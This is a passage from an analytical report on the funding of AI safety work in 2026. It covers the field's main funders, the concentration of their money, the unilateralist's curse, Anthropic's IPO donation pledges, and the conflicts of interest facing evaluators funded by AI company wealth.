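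Coefficient Giving has also delegated some decisions. In September 2026 it handed its programme for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot Impact, with a grant to support it. BlueDot takes five days on average to decide on its smallest grants. Applicants get a different decision-maker and a faster answer, but part of the money still comes from Coefficient Giving.

### Lightcone Commons and the end of the Long-Term Future Fund

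Habryka opened his own version of the S-process in July 2026. On *Lightcone Commons*, donors rank the projects they want to fund, the evaluators they want to follow, or both. If several donors want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a donor with $10 million to give would pay up to $100,000 for a project, and a donor with $5 million would pay up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000, so the first pays $66,667 in total and the second pays $83,333. Neither gains by waiting for the other to pay first, as long as both enter their true limits.

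Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, which should ease the overload that SFF suffered. They earn 2% of the money they direct, so an evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000. This pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for winning donors' trust, which they could do in other ways. Nobody can veto another participant's grant. Donors can also give trusted people budgets for immediate grants. The next round repays these grants if it supports the same projects.

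The first round was expected to distribute about $45 million, roughly double the original plan. Applications closed in August, and recommendations were due two months later. By 1 November the platform had published no list of grants, though at least one recipient had announced its grant. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds, with decisions made within two to three weeks.

Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other donors matched it. Together with Moskovitz's $5 million, this made up about 60% of the tentative budget. The platform's evaluators include Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, who also evaluated grants for SFF in 2025. Lightcone Commons therefore gives applicants another chance at funding, though partly with the same donors and advisers.

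Another $2 million or so came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, and anyone could donate to it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers explained that AI safety now had many other funders and that the managers had found more useful work elsewhere. There was also friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's legal home. The fund had independent judges, but the Centre had to make the payments, and some of the most promising grants, such as those to individuals or companies, carried legal and reputational risks for it. The manager had gradually come to consider only grants that the Centre could easily handle.

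The managers kept control of about $2.8 million for existing applicants, most of it to go through Lightcone Commons, and gave about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone waived its fees because Habryka had been one of the managers. A commenter welcomed the waiver but said that personal ties were a bigger conflict of interest than fees, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money.

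Small donors lost more than applicants did. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explained that its evaluation of the old fund could not be relied on to judge a new team. Longview Philanthropy was closing its Emerging Challenges Fund at about the same time. For someone giving $500 a year, Lightcone Commons is not a substitute, because it asks donors to consider giving at least $50,000 in a round.

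### Pooling money from many donors

Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, has tried to diversify its donors rather than its decision-makers. It pools money from "well over a dozen donors across several countries" and says that none of them dominates. It refuses money from governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees. Its staff look for projects, mainly in Asia and Europe, and do not accept unsolicited requests. Grantees would probably lose only a small part of their support if one donor left. However, the leaders of a project that the staff misjudged could not appeal to another evaluator at Astralis.

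Overlap among the people involved is harder to avoid. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lowe Lundin, who heads the new fund, previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis. Lundin is also an evaluator on Lightcone Commons.

| System | Who decides | How fast | Main check | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF's S-process | Part-time evaluators, weighted by donors | About five months | Discussion among evaluators; donors' final say | Tallinn and Moskovitz |
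| Speculation Grants | One of about 40 individuals | Before the main round | Later changes to the individual's budget | SFF's donors |
| Manifund regranting | One regrantor | Days to weeks | Public proposals and grants | Individual donors and other funds |
| Lightcone Commons | Donors, usually through evaluators they choose | About two months after the first deadline | Donors compare evaluators' reasoning | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller donors |
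| Astralis | Its own staff and boards | No open applications | Oversight by its boards | More than a dozen donors |

SFF divides decisions among the most people but draws its money from the fewest donors, so it is more useful to a grantee worried about a funder's blind spots. Astralis has the most donors and the fewest decision-makers, so it is more useful to a grantee worried that a donor will go bankrupt.

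### Would two Coefficient Givings be better than one?

In July 2026 Jack Lewars, who runs the donor advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy, said he would rather have a second funder just like Coefficient Giving than have Coefficient Giving double in size. He thought the wealth coming from AI companies offered a rare chance to create one, because almost nobody else had enough money.

Lewars judged concentration by whether another funder could take over as a grantee's main supporter. He thought many of Coefficient Giving's grantees had no such alternative. He had sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He did not count GiveWell as a counterweight in global health, because Coefficient Giving had sent about $1 billion through it. He also doubted that one organisation could handle both $100,000 grants to new projects and $100 million grants to large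 ones, because the two need different timetables and tolerance for risk.

Lewars also argued that a large grantmaker could at most double its giving in a year. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving together gave about $1.4 billion in 2025, so doubling would take them to about $2.8 billion. If new donors gave them much more than that, some of the money would go unspent until later.

He considered several objections:

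- New funders might simply hire staff away from the existing ones, since senior grantmakers are scarce. He accepted that the process would be messy.
- They might hire people with the same views, which would add little diversity. He answered that there was plenty of talent outside effective altruism, including some of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who had recently lost their jobs.
- Less experienced funders would make worse grants at first, and separate organisations would duplicate work. He agreed, but saw this as a short-term price for a long-term benefit.
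- Funders would have to coordinate, or two of them might pay for the same thing. He accepted this cost too.
- With more funders, a harmful project would be more likely to find one willing to back it. He called this objection "real and serious", and thought it justified having a handful of large professional funders but not having only one.

Lewars acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he advises donors and manages a fund that he wants to grow. His comparison also leaves out the possibility that two separate funders could both rely on Moskovitz and Tuna, or hire from the same circle, which would give grantees little extra protection. The case for a second Coefficient Giving is strongest if its money and staff both come from elsewhere.

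### The unilateralist's curse

The last objection rests on a danger that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. When several well-meaning people can each act alone, the one who acts is usually the most optimistic, so the group acts more often than it should. If each funder has a 10% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, and five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

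Having more funders helps good projects too. If each of five funders has a 40% chance of recognising a good project, at least one will recognise it 92% of the time. Funders can also agree to require more than one approval, which changes both figures.

| Rule | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides | 40% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 92% | 41% |
| Any two of five | 66% | 8% |
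| Any three of five | 32% | 1% |

Requiring a majority nearly eliminates the harmful projects, but it also rejects more good ones than a single funder would. Requiring two out of five does better than a single funder on both counts. With these numbers, requiring a second backer for risky projects could give a field many of the benefits of having several funders without the curse.

If a project needs only one funder's approval, the best number of funders depends on how common and how damaging harmful projects are. Adding a funder to n existing ones raises the chance of supporting a good project by 0.4 × 0.6ⁿ, and a harmful one by 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. If the two kinds are equally common, and a harmful project does as much damage as a good one does good, four funders are best and a fifth does more harm than good. If good projects are nine times as common as harmful ones, the best number rises to nine.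 If the two kinds are equally common but harmful projects do three times as much damage, adding a second funder makes things worse. This fits Lewars's preference for a handful of funders. He expected fewer than fifteen large funders, but with fifteen acting independently, there would be a 79% chance that at least one backed a given harmful project.

Independence here means that a funder is no more or less likely to make a mistake when another funder has made the same one. Funders who read the same authors, consult the same experts and hire each other's staff aren't independent. If all five always reached the same verdict, they would back the harmful project 10% of the time and the good one 40% of the time, as a single funder would. If they agreed automatically on half of all projects and judged the rest independently, the figures would be about 25% and 66%. The overlap among SFF, Lightcone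 Commons and the Transformative AI Fund therefore weakens the curse but also reduces the chance that one of them will notice a good project the others missed.

Lewars pointed out that the 2016 paper does not recommend putting one person in charge. It suggests that people who could act alone should share information and give weight to each other's views. Sharing facts, such as a record of misconduct, helps every funder judge better, but sharing verdicts is riskier because if funders simply copy a respected colleague's refusal, one person is again deciding for everyone. SFF lets evaluators publicly disown a grant without blocking it. In 2025, a company called Ovelle Bio received a $667,000 recommendation with two such objections, so the donor knew about the disagreement and could still decide to pay.

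## 2026: money from AI companies and the independence of AI safety

Funders expected to give AI safety more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while Coefficient Giving's share of the total shrank. The table uses the November 2026 edition of Manifund's list of funders. Most of the 2025 figures are for grants already made, but those for 2026 are forecasts or targets.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | 2026, expected ($ million) | Share |
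|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
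| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.54 | | 0.33 | |

Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that works on AI misuse and the welfare of AI systems, among other things. The four smaller funders are BlueDot Impact, Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund (with its predecessor) and the GTR AI Safety Fund. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund over three to seven years.

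Coefficient's share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because the other funders' combined giving grows from $157 million to $852 million. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for about two fifths of the fall in the index. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62% and the index would be 0.42.

The forecasts are uncertain. Coefficient's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, not only AI. By 1 November its public lists showed $287 million of relevant grants for the year. Three large grants announced elsewhere, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, bring the total to about $527 million. If that were the final figure, Coefficient's share would be 38%. That share is a low estimate, because Coefficient publishes grants late and the other funders' totals include money they have not yet granted. Longview's $200 million is a target, which it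 has since removed from its website.

Some money appears in the table twice because other listed funders give through BlueDot and Manifund. Deleting BlueDot's and Manifund's rows would raise Coefficient's 2026 share by less than one percentage point.

Tracing the money back to its original donors makes more difference. Moskovitz's gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons come to about $34 million. If he and Tuna also supplied all of Coefficient's $1 billion, they would account for 56% of the 2026 total, and the index by donor would be about 0.35. But Coefficient now has other donors, and if they supplied 14% of its AI grants, roughly their share of all its giving in 2024, the couple's share would be 48% and the index about 0.27. On the same assumption, the couple's share in 2025 was 62%. So one couple still provides about half of the field's funding, and no other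 funder has yet become the second Coefficient Giving that Lewars wanted.

### Pledged, saleable and granted

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could change these proportions completely. The company sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is about $16 billion each and, in total, nearly 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014.

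Nobody can enforce the founders' pledges. Anthropic describes them in its listing documents as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children, so one founder's first gift may have nothing to do with effective altruism.

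About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock at $95 a share, which would bring in $53 billion of matching shares. The average match would then be 2.3 to 1, so about two thirds of the pledged stock would qualify for the three-to-one rate. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg writes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic told prospective investors about a non-cash expense for its giving.

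The company has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to non-profits or give money directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose out because of AI. The fund won't use the shares for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic's own safety research will stay inside the company, so the fund may give little or nothing to AI safety organisations.

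The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. American private foundations generally must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but this fund does not have to. When Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the plan, it had not said who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

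| Source | Value at $83 a share | When the shares can move | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | Some after about 180 days, the rest within a year | Undecided |
| Employees' pledges | About $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Each employee's choice |
| Anthropic's match | About $46 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts | Each employee's choice |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable | None announced |

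The four amounts total about $248 billion, and each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $3 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and had fallen to $87.64 two trading days later. If they rose to 45% above the offering price, the total would be around $360 billion, and the share price would be close to the $124.50 at which the board can reportedly enlarge the fund.

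Very little of this money can move yet. Most holders have to wait up to 180 days before selling, and the founders up to 365, though the timing of the company's results could shorten both periods. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before spring. When they can, many will use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. Donors cannot take back shares they put into these accounts, so such gifts are more binding than the founders' pledges. But the accounts have no yearly payout requirement, so the money may stay there for years.

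Anthropic's existing commitments include $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps non-profits use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, of which $500,000 has been paid out so far. It also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Together these equal less than 0.2% of the $248 billion, and only the gift to Public First Action is for AI safety.

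Historians and critics of philanthropy disagree about how much of the rest will follow. Benjamin Soskis, who studies the history of giving, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thought the sense of danger around AI might make these donors hurry. The philosopher Kathleen Stock was more sceptical, arguing in *Effective Altruism’s big payday* (2026) that utilitarians easily persuade themselves that spending on their own comfort serves the general good. The size of the match gives employees a reason to donate, since keeping one share instead of donating it may deprive charity of four shares. The founders have no disclosed incentive of this kind.

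### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns 26% of OpenAI, so its giving does not depend on individuals keeping a promise. By late September 2026 it had announced seven commitments worth $815 million across all its programmes, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. The Foundation counts approved agreements toward its stated goal of $1 billion in a year, though they may take longer to pay out.

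Its AI safety grants are harder to trace. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million for "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models, biological and cyber threats, and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, according to Manifund, and AI safety groups had no way to apply. The $250 million in the table is therefore an estimate of grants that outsiders cannot yet check, and it covers more than AI safety.

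The foundation had three publicly named staff in this programme. If they handled the whole $250 million, each would be responsible for about $83 million, compared with $13 million for each of the roughly 75 people at Coefficient Giving who work on AI. A small team with that much money will probably make a few very large grants or rely on other funders' research. In July it hired the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, so Schmidt Sciences, an older funder, lost an experienced grantmaker.

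### Another fortune tied to one company

In 2021 the FTX founders held 36% of the money committed to effective altruism. Anthropic could easily come to matter more. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article from early 2026, implies that Moskovitz was then worth about $10 billion. If a tenth of the Anthropic money, or about $25 billion, went to the movement's causes, Anthropic shares would account for about 70% of that money and Moskovitz's fortune combined. The OpenAI Foundation is a second source of funding whose value depends on the AI industry.

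The resemblance to FTX has limits. Anthropic has large revenues from real customers, and as a listed company it must publish audited accounts. Most of FTX's value vanished in a week, whereas a 90% fall in Anthropic's shares would still leave the founders' pledges worth $11 billion. Once the restrictions on selling end, donors can sell some of their shares and buy safer assets, which Bankman-Fried largely could not do.

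Clawback is also much less likely, because these donations, unlike FTX's, would not come from an insolvent company. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project and writes about giving, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of lawfully earned equity even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Employees who donate shares are giving away their own property, so Anthropic's creditors would have no obvious claim on it. Cash that Anthropic itself donates is somewhat more exposed, but only if the company became insolvent.

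A charity can plan badly around expected donations even if no donor ever takes money back. Kaufman suggested in December 2025 that donors give sooner, because money would be scarcer before the Anthropic shares became saleable than after. If a charity expects $1 million this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 adds 10% to its budget this year but only 1% next year, and money now may help it prepare to use the larger sum. But small donors who follow this advice are also relying on Anthropic's success. If the $10 million never comes, they will have spent savings the charity badly needs, and the charity will have hired people it cannot pay.

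Some grantees are preparing in ways that would be useful anyway. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment to supply more of the mobile phones that recipients need to get the money. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs the Wild Animal Initiative, one of the groups that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024. He told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and that he expected mid-sized donors to matter a great deal.

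AI safety is partly protected against a fall in Anthropic's shares in a way that other causes are not. If the shares fell because AI had stopped improving, there would be less money for work on AI risk, but that work would also be less urgent. This protection would fail if the shares fell because a competitor had overtaken Anthropic, since AI would be as dangerous as before and AI safety researchers would have less money.

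### Who pays the evaluators?

Many AI safety organisations test AI companies' models, check their safety claims or campaign for laws that would restrict them. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The new version recommends that companies have outside bodies review their safety claims and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the revision, pointed out that such independence is difficult because many of the company's staff belong to the same social circles as potential reviewers and "could be a major source of donations" to them.

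Even a donor with charitable motives can prefer friendly reviewers. A report that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1% would reduce the money promised to charity by about $2.5 billion, which is more than all the funders in the table together expect to give AI safety in 2026. A founder who sincerely wants to prevent malaria deaths therefore has a charitable reason to hope the report is wrong. Such a donor may find other groups' work more convincing, even if they never ask an evaluator to change its findings.

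Transformer expected this to favour groups that run evaluations, do alignment research or write practical governance rules. It thought Anthropic staff would probably give little to groups that want AI development to stop, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Groups pushing for less regulation would probably miss out as well, so donors would be favouring the middle of the debate rather than simply whatever raised the share price. Transformer disclosed its own interest here, which is that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

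Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient does have ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who used to lead Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, and Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. But Coefficient has also funded groups whose proposals the AI companies opposed. A funder with no ties to Anthropic might also have refused because it thought a campaign for a pause was unlikely to work, so the refusal alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

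Groups like PauseAI can also seek funding from Tallinn, whose stated priorities include speed limits for AI, veto committees and off-switches, according to Manifund. He is providing $34 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, about 3% of what Coefficient expects to spend. A campaign that both Coefficient and Anthropic's staff dislike can survive on his funding, but it will have trouble growing as fast as the rest of the field.

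There are good replies to the general worry. Anthropic employs about 5,300 people, and some of them disagree with its policies and may pay for criticism of it. The company itself gave $40 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI regulation. Anthropic also has little use for an evaluator that everyone regards as its friend, because the evaluator's approval would not reassure regulators or customers. These replies are weakest for work that would slow the company down a lot, because employees' views, their charitable plans and their employer's interests most often align on such work.

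Hiring may make the donors more alike. Stock cites a former employee who recalled an interviewer asking whether he would commit two thirds of his equity to charity. He was unsure whether the job depended on his answer. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, noted that the company still encourages new staff to pledge shares. He objected that effective altruists believe they know better than everyone else where their riches should go, but most large donors believe that too. The more specific problem in AI safety is that the donors and the people who check on them learned what good safety work looks like from the same teachers.

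### Predictions that could settle it

In spring 2026 a writer on the EA Forum turned this worry into an argument about structure. A drug company that pays for the institute testing its drugs has created a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, because the institute would find it hard to report a failure. In the same way, many sincere donations might leave AI safety organisations unable to say that Anthropic should be restrained, although no donor intended it. The writer accepted that this was a concern to investigate and not a finding, and offered three things to look for within five years:

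1. Money from Anthropic equity makes up more than 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits.
2. Groups that recommend binding limits on AI development grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
3. METR, a non-profit that tests what the most advanced AI models can do, grows more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless governments or other outside funders support it.

The writer would admit being wrong if more than half of the field's money came from outside the AI industry and the field's findings were leading to binding constraints on Anthropic.

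The table above gives a baseline for the first prediction. If all the listed funders kept giving $1,852 million a year, Anthropic's money would reach 40% of the total at

0.4 ÷ 0.6 × $1,852 million ≈ $1,235 million a year

That is 0.7% of the $178 billion that the founders, the employees and the match might provide at the offering price, so the prediction could come true even if Anthropic's people give AI safety a very small part of their wealth. If it did, that would prove that the field's funding was concentrated, but not that anyone had become less critical.

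The other two predictions have similar problems. Campaigns for binding limits might grow slowly because they are unpopular or badly run. METR refuses much of the money in question, so it could fall behind its competitors even if every donor were impartial. A better test would take evaluators that accept such money and compare how their funding changes after they publish findings that hurt Anthropic and after they publish reassuring ones. Researchers could do the same for the OpenAI Foundation's grantees once the foundation names them. Even then, the data would not include reports that people were afraid to write.

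### Refusing the money, or giving the shares away

Organisations have started to protect themselves, in very different ways.

| Who | Safeguard | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major risk decisions | Other employees, though METR says it is much stricter in practice |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Takes no money from companies at the frontier of AI or from their employees | Former employees and investors |
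| Astralis Foundation | Takes no money from major AI companies or their employees | Its grantees, which may accept such money from others |
| Epoch AI | None of this kind; it accepts money from large AI companies | The conflict itself |
| Coefficient Giving | By default, gives away its equity in the AI companies it invests in | Its donors' and staff's other ties to AI companies |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit | Who runs the non-profit and what it funds |

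METR's rule covers the people who have the most power over its work. METR told Transformer that it had turned down donations to protect both its impartiality and its appearance of impartiality. But if AI company wealth came to supply 40% of the field's funding, a group that refused it would have to compete with many others for the remaining 60%. Well-known evaluators can afford to do this more easily than new ones, so strict rules may leave the field with a few independent organisations and many that depend on AI company money.

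Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is an example of why a group might take the money. AI companies are among the few sources large enough to balance Coefficient Giving's funding, and a group paid by several competing companies depends less on any one of them. But those companies share an interest in avoiding strict regulation. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on donations from AI company staff when Transformer wrote about them. Having no published policy is the least satisfactory position, because outsiders cannot tell which donations such a group would refuse.

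Money that passes through a grantmaker can avoid most of these rules. An Anthropic engineer could give to a donor-advised fund, which gives to one of Coefficient's funds, which then supports an evaluator. Coefficient is looking for donors of more than $250,000 a year, and Anthropic's newly rich employees are obvious candidates. If they supplied 40% of a fund that pays half of an evaluator's budget, a fifth of that budget would come from Anthropic shares, and the evaluator might not know. It could ask its funders where their money comes from and limit the total, but none of the policies described here includes this.

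Coefficient introduced its own safeguard on 22 October 2026. Coefficient and Good Ventures sometimes invest in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity. By default, they will now donate all their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their AI policy grants do not affect their own wealth. Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The foundation is a sensible choice because it buys bednets and has no role in AI policy, but the value of the shares it receives is very uncertain. The policy does not apply to the personal holdings of Coefficient's staff or of outside donors to its funds.

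A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna told the New York Times that they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. This removes the simplest objection to their funding of groups that monitor the company. But they have not named the non-profit, and if it supports causes they care about, they still have a reason to want the shares to rise, as Anthropic's founders do. Anthropic asks the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust to have no financial interest in the company, a stricter standard than most AI safety funders have set for themselves.

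A company can also pay for safety research without choosing who gets the money. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business back the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million that the UK government's AI Security Institute set up with them and several philanthropic funders. A researcher who wins one of its grants depends less on any single company than a researcher whom that company pays directly, but the companies can still decline to contribute to the next round.
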